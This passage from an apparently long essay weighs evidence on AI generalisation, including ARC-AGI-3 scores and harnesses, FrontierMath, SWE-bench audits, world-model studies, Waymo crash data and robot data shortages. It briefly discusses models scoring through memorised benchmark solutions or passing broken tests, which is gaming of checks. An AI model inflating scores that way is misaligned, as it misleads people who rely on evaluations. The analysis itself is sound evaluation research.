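They called their measure an upper bound because a smaller network might do as well, and one later did. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a model whose internal memories fade at different speeds, as some processes in a real neuron do. It imitated the simulated neuron as well as the earlier network had, with about 53,000 weights instead of about 10 million. A version that first grouped neighbouring inputs into branches needed only 8,000. Much of the apparent complexity therefore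 came from using a network with an unsuitable inductive bias.

These studies also measure what a neuron does with random input, which may be far more than the brain uses. Engineers need complicated equations to describe the currents in a transistor, but a computer uses it mainly as a switch. A more direct test is to vary the complexity of the neurons inside a working network. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) does this by changing the number of memories in each neuron while keeping the number of neurons fixed.

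The most careful estimate for the whole brain is in Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how many operations per second would be enough to do everything the brain can do. An operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

| Method | Basis | Operations per second |
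|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Signals passing between neurons, and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Function | Artificial systems that do part of the brain's job, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ from the visual cortex, 10¹² to 10²⁰ from the retina |
| Energy | The least energy needed to erase a bit, at the brain's 20 watts | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Signal traffic in the brain compared with that in computers | from 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

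Carlsmith relies most on the first method. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals pass through synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

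The complexity of single neurons could greatly raise estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain. If each of the 10 million weights in the network of Beniaguev and colleagues takes about one operation per millisecond, simulating one neuron takes 10¹⁰ operations per second and simulating 10¹¹ neurons takes 10²¹, the figure Carlsmith also gives. On the same rough assumption, the 8,000-weight model of Spieler and colleagues lowers the total to about 10¹⁸. A better description of the same simulated cell lowers the estimate about a thousandfold, which shows how uncertain these estimates are.

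Even if we knew exactly how much computation it takes to match the brain, we would not know how hard it is to build a machine as capable as a person. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, above the top of Carlsmith's main range, but nobody had a program that would give it human abilities. As Carlsmith stresses, developers also need to create such a program, and training one takes suitable data and much more computation than running it.

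A high estimate of the brain's computation also doesn't mean that a machine needs that much. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many would be enough for a new one. The count proves that a bridge can be built with that many bricks, but a better design might use far fewer. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers with a tiny fraction of the brain's computation because it uses a different method. Nobody knows how much computation a similar shortcut could save in finding a spoon.

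Mitchell objects to Carlsmith's estimate for a different reason. She thinks it treats the body as unnecessary ("No body needed!"). But his estimate covers only running a finished system, so it would stay the same even if he accepted that a machine must first spend years handling real objects to become that capable.

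## How AI systems do on problems unlike their training data

Machines have improved fastest in fields with plenty of examples and answers that a program can check, which makes it hard to tell whether they can go beyond what they have practised. The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system's skill at a task is not enough to show this. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have a general ability to learn. A chess program may be strong because its programmers built in knowledge of the game or because it played millions of practice games. Chollet writes that developers with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data can raise a system's skill as far as they like without making it any better at new tasks.

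He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula gives a system a score for each task it learns of

*G* / (*P* + *E*),

and averages these scores over a chosen range of tasks. *G* measures how far the task goes beyond the situations the system practised on. *P* is how much it knew about the task at the start, and *E* is how much relevant information it took in while learning. Suppose two machines learn to use an unfamiliar coffee maker equally well, and *P* is 1 for both. If *E* is 1 for the first machine and 9 for the second, the first scores five times as high.

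Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general, so his formula can't score an actual system. The definition may also be too narrow. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That is enough here, since a system that learns unfamiliar tasks from little practice must be going beyond its data.

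### Three generations of puzzles

As a practical substitute for the formula, Chollet made the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Suppose the "before" grid in the first pair has a grey line along the bottom and three red squares scattered above it. In the "after" grid, each square has moved straight down to rest on the line. A person might guess that squares fall. That guess doesn't fit the second pair, where the line runs down the right-hand side and the squares have moved right until they touch it. The rule "squares move to the line" fits both pairs. In the test grid the line is at the top, so the squares should move up.

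The examples don't strictly prove this, because "squares move to the line unless the line is at the top" fits them too. The solver needs an inductive bias towards simple rules about objects and movement. Chollet restricted the puzzles to ideas of this kind, which psychologists believe people have from early childhood, so that schooling would not help much.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as the first set, but solvers must combine several rules or treat a shape as an instruction. People take about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first set. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of this research, the best systems in the 2025 competition repeatedly proposed, checked and revised solutions. This method suits the format because a program can test any proposed rule on the example pairs.

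The third generation gives no examples to check against. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a set of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures. Later levels combine what the player discovered in earlier ones.

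The ARC Prize Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, meaning that each game can be finished by at least some people. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the foundation's study of 458 members of the public, in which at least two people finished each game on their first attempt. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. Across the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). A typical person would therefore fail to finish many of the games.

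### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The score for a level depends on how many moves the player makes. If the human baseline is *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, the level earns (*h*/*a*)², with a small bonus for beating the baseline. An AI that takes 100 moves when the baseline is 10 therefore gets 1%. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so those who got stuck don't affect it. Later levels carry more weight.

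A model that finished every level of ARC-AGI-3 but took four times as many moves as people would score only about 6%. Even allowing for this scoring, the first results were very low. A model could have earned 6.7% on a five-level game by completing only the first level, which is deliberately easy, as efficiently as people do. At the release in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored lower, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

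Then the scores rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model under the same standard conditions and 99.9% under different ones. Within six months, it was clear that the March scores did not mark a permanent limit on what language models could do.

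The two scores for Astra come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each turn. OpenAI's own harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's context window.

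| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Within the standard harness, it also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

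The common comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of a better memory. Sol also improved with these memory settings. Its low score had puzzled OpenAI because, by the company's account, Sol had proved a longstanding conjecture about networks and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level under the official conditions, but Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning. The Decoder compared Sol's resulting 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the easier public games.

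Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. This doesn't fit well with ARC Prize's description of the adapter behind the higher score. The adapter lets Astra keep its earlier thoughts, which gives no hint about how a particular game works, and people who take the test keep theirs too. Other harnesses do contain such hints. A team at Duke University built one while looking at some of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The standard score is still better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface, but the adapter score is a better estimate of what Astra can do when it can remember its earlier thoughts.

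### Practice on lookalikes

A more serious doubt about both scores is that Astra may have trained on similar games. The foundation believes this already happened with the two earlier generations. It kept the official test puzzles private, but a model can generate millions of similar ones and train on them with an automatic checker, as it can in mathematics. The official puzzles are then no longer very different from its training data.

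Some evidence suggests that models had seen the older puzzles. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither the puzzles' name nor this code, yet the model used the right colours in its reasoning. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model had an outstanding score on ARC-AGI-1, but OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained the model on 75% of that dataset. Training on published practice puzzles is legitimate, but it makes the score a weaker guide to how a model does on other problems.

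ARC Prize gave the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different mechanics from the public ones, and it tries to keep specially prepared systems off the official leaderboard. But it can't see how OpenAI trained Astra. The format had been public since a preview in July 2025, which left plenty of time for anyone to build thousands of similar games. ARC Prize has published no evidence that OpenAI did so.

The way Astra played is some evidence that it was really learning during the game. It invented a compact notation for each game, in which "retract10 to2", for instance, meant shortening the mechanism of colour 10 to length 2. In the adapter, at maximum effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about 52% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected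 AI to need many more moves than people even where it succeeded. But this efficiency could also come from practice, since someone who had played ten thousand such games would also beat first-time players.

Counting moves also measures only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency. His *P* and *E* would include relevant learning from before the test, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves made during it. People also bring decades of experience to the test, but Astra has processed far more text than any person could read. Astra's standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games in that set, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for a win.

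ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what happens in a kitchen. I think the scores disprove the claim that language models can only repeat patterns in their data, but not the weaker claim that they first need a lot of practice with the same kind of problem.

### Mathematics with and without known answers

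The foundation deliberately picked its puzzles from a small part of the range of possible tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Low scores at each release therefore partly reflect how the designers choose puzzles. Narayanan makes a similar criticism of Moravec's paradox. Research mathematics is a useful contrast because nearly everyone finds it hard.

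FrontierMath, a set of math problems commissioned by Epoch AI, tests how AI systems do on problems unlike their training data. Mathematicians write new problems with definite answers, such as a large number, that a program can check and that are hard to guess. The hardest group, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September.

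Because of the correction, the scores of 5% and 97.6% don't come from identical tests. Errors in the old answers would have caused some correct solutions to be marked wrong. But the launch score was so low that the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

Astra is very unlikely to have found the answers on the internet, because most of the problems are unpublished. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, though Epoch AI withholds others. Even if OpenAI never trained on them, the problems are new cases in a field where models can be trained endlessly with automatic checks. They demand skill at finding proofs and calculations but are only a mild test of distribution shift, since a new theorem in number theory may be closer to Astra's training than an unfamiliar coffee maker is.

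AI systems can't solve open problems by copying known answers. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, ranging from obscure puzzles to famous conjectures. In one run with a fixed budget for each problem, AI solved only two of 68 open Erdős problems. This is a much lower rate than on FrontierMath, where people have already solved every problem and chose each one partly because its answer can be checked.

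Solving two out of 68 problems still counts in the machines' favour, because one correct new proof shows that a system can produce something its data did not contain. It would be unreasonable to count the other 66 as failures to reach human level, since people had not solved them either. The fixed budget matters because it shows how often the method works, whereas a company that announces one famous success may have tried hundreds of other problems without reporting the results.

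Someone also has to check that a supposedly open problem had not already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers he did not know about. The literature search was useful, but it did not produce new solutions.

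### Flawed tests in programming

Contamination is easiest to see in tests built from public material. SWE-bench contains 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model must change the code so that the project's own tests pass. Engineers checked 500 of these problems to make SWE-benchVerified. Leading models solved about 80% of them. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

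Landgrebe and Smith use this audit to attack the evidence for general intelligence. They claim that the world never settles into a fixed distribution, and they also invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They cite an experiment in which some commercial models could guess a multiple-choice option that the researchers had hidden, which suggests that the models had seen the questions before. They also cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no existing method detects such contamination reliably in every setting. They conclude that high scores often measure how developers trained a model for the test.

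The SWE-bench audit supports only part of this, because it found both memorised solutions, which raise a model's score, and tests that reject correct code, which lower it. The flawed problems in the sample come to about 82, or 16% of the full set. If no correct solution could pass their tests, even a perfect programmer with no memory of the answers would score only about 84%. The audit is a good reason to distrust the 80% score, but it doesn't establish that the true figure was lower.

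Landgrebe and Smith's other example is SWE-bench Pro, which Xiang Deng and colleagues designed to have longer tasks and less contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release in 2025, compared with over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith concede that some of this gap reflects harder tasks, but they call the contrast striking and treat it as a sign that models cannot cope with novelty. Deng and colleagues reported the 23% for the public part of the test, taken from projects whose licences they hoped would discourage companies from training on them. Landgrebe and Smith describe the test as built from private commercial code, but that code was in a separate set, where models scored lower still.

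The argument is much weaker now that scores on SWE-bench Pro have risen from 23% to about 80%, which should not have happened if the earlier score had shown a lasting inability to handle unfamiliar code. But OpenAI has also found that roughly 30% of the tasks are broken, so the new figure is questionable. If no correct solution could pass a broken task, a model could score at most 70% by solving the tasks as described. A model that scores 80% must then have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps by remembering the published fix or guessing a requirement missing from the description. Some tests may also be so lax that wrong code passes.

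Even so, the flaws can't explain the whole rise. About 70 of every 100 tasks are sound, and in 2025 the best models solved at most 23 of those, or 33%. If today's best models passed all 30 broken tasks, they would still need to solve 50 of the sound ones, or 71%, to reach a total of 80. So even in the least favourable case, the success rate on sound tasks has more than doubled. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from better programming, since the public tasks have been available to train on for a year.

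Secret test questions can show how much a model's score depends on familiarity with public ones. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, rebuilt its main index around a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Chinese open models' scores fell by tens of per cent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. Such a fall would be expected if their developers had trained them towards the public questions, but it may also have happened because ambiguous tasks need different abilities.

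Landgrebe and Smith write that the audits weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but do not prove it impossible. They predict that machines will fail tests whose material is constantly renewed. ARC-AGI-3's private games come close to such tests, so Astra's success counts against the prediction, unless Landgrebe and Smith require the test to be as open-ended as everyday life. Their paper does not mention the games, though it is dated five weeks after Astra's result.

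### Predicting the route without learning the map

A model can pass a fair test on new cases without learning the rule behind them. In 2024, for example, Vafa and colleagues tested navigation networks that they had trained on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi rides in Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks produced was legal, and they found good routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training.

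Vafa and colleagues used two checks to test whether the networks had learned the street map. A network that had learned it would allow the same continuations after two routes ending at the same junction, and different continuations after two routes ending at different junctions. The networks often failed one check or the other. When the researchers reconstructed a map to fit a network's behaviour, it contained streets that do not exist, including some that would have to pass over others.

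The faults hardly mattered on ordinary trips but became serious when trips were disrupted. When the researchers forced detours on 1% of turns, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds, although a driver who knew the map would have found another way. The choice of training routes was partly responsible. A network trained on random wandering coped far better than one trained on the shortest routes, because training on only the shortest routes does little to teach a network the side streets.

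Their second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), turned to planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated solar systems until it predicted future positions very accurately. According to Newton, the force between two bodies is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is here a constant of nature. The researchers then trained the network briefly to predict forces, and searched for the simplest formula that matched its answers. If it had relied on Newton's law to predict the orbits, this step should have been easy. Instead they got a strange formula, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. Leading language models of mid-2025 also failed to recover the law when the researchers gave them examples.

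Someone can make good predictions without knowing the law that explains them. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity, and an astronomer can forecast next year's positions from the ellipse alone. But such predictions can fail when the situation changes. If the Sun suddenly lost most of its mass, Newton's law implies that the Earth would escape from its orbit, while someone who knew only the ellipse would expect the Earth to keep following it.

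In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply to this work, Ziming Liu and colleagues trained such a network to predict positions as continuous numbers rather than tokens, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit and came to represent the forces instead. The failure Vafa and colleagues found is therefore not a limit on neural networks in general. But by restricting the network to recent positions, the researchers built in a strong assumption that a planet's next move depends on its present state and not on its whole history.

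Larger models can also write the rules down. In one ARC-AGI-3 experiment, Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to plan routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. A model that does this doesn't need the map in its weights beforehand. Nobody has yet reported the same orbit experiment on Astra. A fair repeat would need an invented law, since Newton's law is in physics textbooks.

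Vafa and colleagues could draw precise conclusions because they chose all the training data for their small networks. With commercial models, outsiders have to infer which problems are new to the model. Keeping the questions private rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have trained on similar questions. A first proof of an open problem rules out a known answer and a lucky guess, but it shows little about how the model would do outside mathematics. Suddenly changing the rules, as with the detours, is the most direct test of whether a system has learned something that carries over to new situations, but a company can also train for detours once it expects them.

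Researchers can avoid this problem by designing a new kind of task in secret and testing models whose training ended before it was announced, since the developers can't have prepared for the format. ARC Prize is already considering what its next generation of tests should cover. Astra's score on the day that test is released, with its memory intact and no further training, would be better evidence of generalisation than its 99.9%.

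## Driving and robots as tests in the physical world

Self-driving vehicles encounter unexpected situations that no test designer chose. A mattress falls off a lorry, a police officer waves cars onto the wrong side of the road, or a power cut turns off every traffic light in a district. Such situations make up the long tail, in which each kind is rare but there are so many kinds that drivers encounter one fairly often.

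Suppose there are 5,000 kinds of unfamiliar situation and each occurs once in ten million miles. A car will meet one every 2,000 miles on average. Someone who drives 12,000 miles will meet about six in a year, but would wait more than 800 years on average for any particular kind. Human drivers can't practise them all, so they have to work out what to do on the spot.

A fleet can pool its experience. By June 2026 the cars of Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In that distance, each of the 5,000 kinds would have come up about 27 times, so engineers would have examples of practically all of them. But if there were 500,000 kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles, a car would still encounter one every 2,000 miles, and the whole fleet would not yet have encountered about three quarters of the kinds.

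Nobody knows which case is closer to real roads, partly because the number of distinct situations depends on how they are described, as does the size of a distribution shift. A driver who avoids anything solid can treat a mattress, a ladder and a dead deer as one kind of obstacle, so a car that generalises well faces a shorter tail of rare situations on the same roads.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

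The most important rare events are deaths. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how much driving it would take to compare them. As Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, report, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Let *R* be the probability of getting through one mile without a death, and *C* the confidence required. The number of miles a fleet must drive without any deaths is then

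*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

For 95% confidence, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of having none. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

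Google had 55 test cars at the time. Even 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish their cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

Waymo has now built up close to 275 million miles, mainly by running a taxi service, but it says that is still too few to compare deaths alone. The total also combines many versions of the software, so it isn't a test of the version on the road today.

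Simulation can provide some evidence earlier. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructing human crashes can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

### What the crash records show

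Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo publishes these rates for its driverless cars in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Over the full distance, Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The largest improvement was at intersections, with 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was smaller, with 88 instead of an expected 169. Waymo counts every crash regardless of who caused it, so in some of these a person may have driven into a Waymo.

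The comparison includes all human drivers, even drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. It also excludes freeway driving. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to account for where its cars drive most in each city, and for injury crashes that people never report to the police.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, supports the main result. After excluding duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for most people to report, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own injury figure of 82%. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Results varied by city, with the overall crash rate only 35% lower in San Francisco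 and 4% higher in Austin, though the cars drove few miles in Austin.

Empty cars might explain part of the fall in injuries, but they can't account for most of it. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, and nobody inside an empty car can get hurt. But airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off fell by 82% too.

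The number of crashes can still rise as the fleet grows. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in the county tripled last year, while the company's crash rate per mile has fallen every year since 2023. About 80% of this year's crashes in the county caused no apparent injury.

### Failures that crash rates miss

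A car can make a dangerous mistake without hitting anything. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars after several had passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports both episodes and describes a couple whose taxi drove through a freeway construction zone the same month while police chased it.

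Waymo stopped its freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to fix how they handled construction zones and ramp closures, and later returned to the freeways. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also restricted its freeway service in other states.

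This record doesn't contradict the low crash rates, which cover ordinary streets, but it is evidence against the idea that more driving will fix every fault. Construction zones are common, though each has its own arrangement of cones, signs and workers. Waymo knew about the problem in May and had thousands of cars collecting examples, but still hadn't solved it six months later. Human drivers sometimes enter closed lanes too, but the ban wasn't based on a comparison with how often they do.

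### Has Waymo beaten the long tail or fenced it off?

Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. It maps an area in detail before offering rides there, and its cars operate at Level 4, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. According to IIHS, no car has reached Level 5, the ability to drive under all conditions. Riders in Los Angeles can't take a Waymo to the airport. Pausing service during floods prevents one kind of surprise but doesn't make the cars any better at handling water.

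When a self-driving car meets something difficult or uncommon, it can request information about the scene from a remote worker. Waymo says this has been part of its design from the beginning and helped the company expand safely. A car that stops and requests help usually avoids a crash, so the crash rate measures the car, the remote staff and the operating limits together. Requests per mile would better measure how many uncommon situations the software can handle alone.

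Stopping and asking has limits. A stationary car is mostly a nuisance on a quiet street but a danger on a freeway. The method also works best when surprises happen one at a time. A power cut gives every car in a district the same unfamiliar problem at once, and during one in San Francisco, some of Waymo's cars shut down.

Still, the geofenced area is large and hard to drive in. Waymo now gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Central San Francisco has cyclists, double-parked vans and people who step out from behind them, and no map records where they will be. The company operates in 15 cities. In October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. In each new city, it starts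 with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

I think Waymo can handle many of the rare situations that arise on the city streets where it operates, and avoids the rest by limiting where it drives. Its record is strong evidence that a machine can drive safely among unpredictable people, but weaker evidence that it can drive wherever a person can, because a person who learned in Phoenix can drive a rental car in Norway in January. If the software had learned to drive in general, it would need little more human help per mile in its first month in an unmapped city than in its fifth year in Phoenix.

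Tesla's cars rely on cameras, without the laser sensors and detailed maps that Waymo depends on, so their success would be better evidence of general driving skill. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. It has since launched the Cybercab there, and federal regulators opened an investigation one day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The investigation does not establish a fault. Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for Tesla because only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS.

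### How far robots are behind on data

Household robots have to handle objects, not just avoid them as cars do. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. To learn to handle objects, robots need video paired with the commands that moved their motors, and the largest such dataset reported at the time held about one year of it.

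Companies collect much of this data by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control through the same task over and over. A fleet would fill the gap in the following times:

| Robots | Running day and night | Running 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 years | 420 years |
| 10,000 | 10 years | 42 years |
| 100,000 | 1 year | 4.2 years |

If people steered all the robots, the last figure would take 100,000 full-time operators. Data from robots that did useful work by themselves would be much cheaper to collect, because customers would pay for it. Waymo's cars, for example, have driven 271.3 million miles, which is more than 1,200 years of driving at 25 miles an hour, though all of that data covers one skill.

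The 100,000-year figure is a rough guide to scale rather than a requirement, because how much a learner gets from data doesn't depend only on the quantity, whether measured in hours or, as LeCun measures it, in bytes. A robot model can also start from a network that has already learned about towels from text and pictures, and may then need far less robot data.

Goldberg accepts Sutton's bitter lesson and expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but he doubts that investors will wait that long. He proposes combining learning with older engineering methods, such as calculating joint angles from geometry, so that robots become reliable enough to earn money in one job while collecting data for the next. His company, Ambi Robotics, does this with parcel-sorting machines, which collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. Goldberg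 has a commercial interest in this approach, but his machines show that real work can produce more robot data than demonstrations alone.

### Why simulated practice helps more with walking

A simulator can produce centuries of practice in a few days of computing. This works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but Goldberg calls simulation "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

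Friction illustrates the difference. Two fingers that each press on a glass with force *N* can hold it up only if

2μ*N* ≥ *W*,

where *W* is its weight and μ measures how well the surfaces grip. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ is 0.2, each must press with 7.5. A robot that learned in a simulator with the first value will drop the wet glass.

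When a robot walks, the floor usually only has to provide enough grip, and a little extra makes no difference. Engineers know the robot's own weight and dimensions from its design, but they don't know those of the objects it will handle. A walking robot that lands slightly wrong can often correct itself with the next step, but a robot that drops a glass can't correct the mistake.

Developers can vary the friction during training, as OpenAI did for its cube-turning hand, so that the robot learns to cope with a range of values. Ideally, the robot would learn to feel an object begin to slip and adjust its grip, because always pressing hard enough to hold the slipperiest glass would crush a strawberry. But nobody has a good model of how soft fingertips and rough surfaces deform against each other, which is needed to simulate that slip accurately.

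Walking isn't fully solved either. Scientific American quotes Rodney Brooks's advice to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot in case it falls.

### What video leaves out about touch

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video of people, but he says it is extremely difficult to recover exact finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture. Brooks thinks even perfect recovery of the movements wouldn't be enough because, as he points out in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, video doesn't record what the hands felt.

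His best evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes four times as long. Her eyes and muscles worked as before. The skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some of these receptors detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

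Brooks also explains why learning from raw data worked in other fields. Speech recognition used sound-processing methods that engineers had developed to preserve what a telephone listener needs to hear. Image recognition used networks built to find the same pattern anywhere in a picture. Language models had writing, which already divides language into symbols. In each case, people had long ago worked out how to record the signal and send it to someone else. People have no such tradition for touch, so nobody yet knows which measurements a robot should learn from.

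Brooks directs this at two makers of humanoid robots. Figure has announced it will teach its robots from everyday first-person video, and Tesla has moved towards using footage from cameras its workers wear. Brooks predicts that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a stake in the outcome too.

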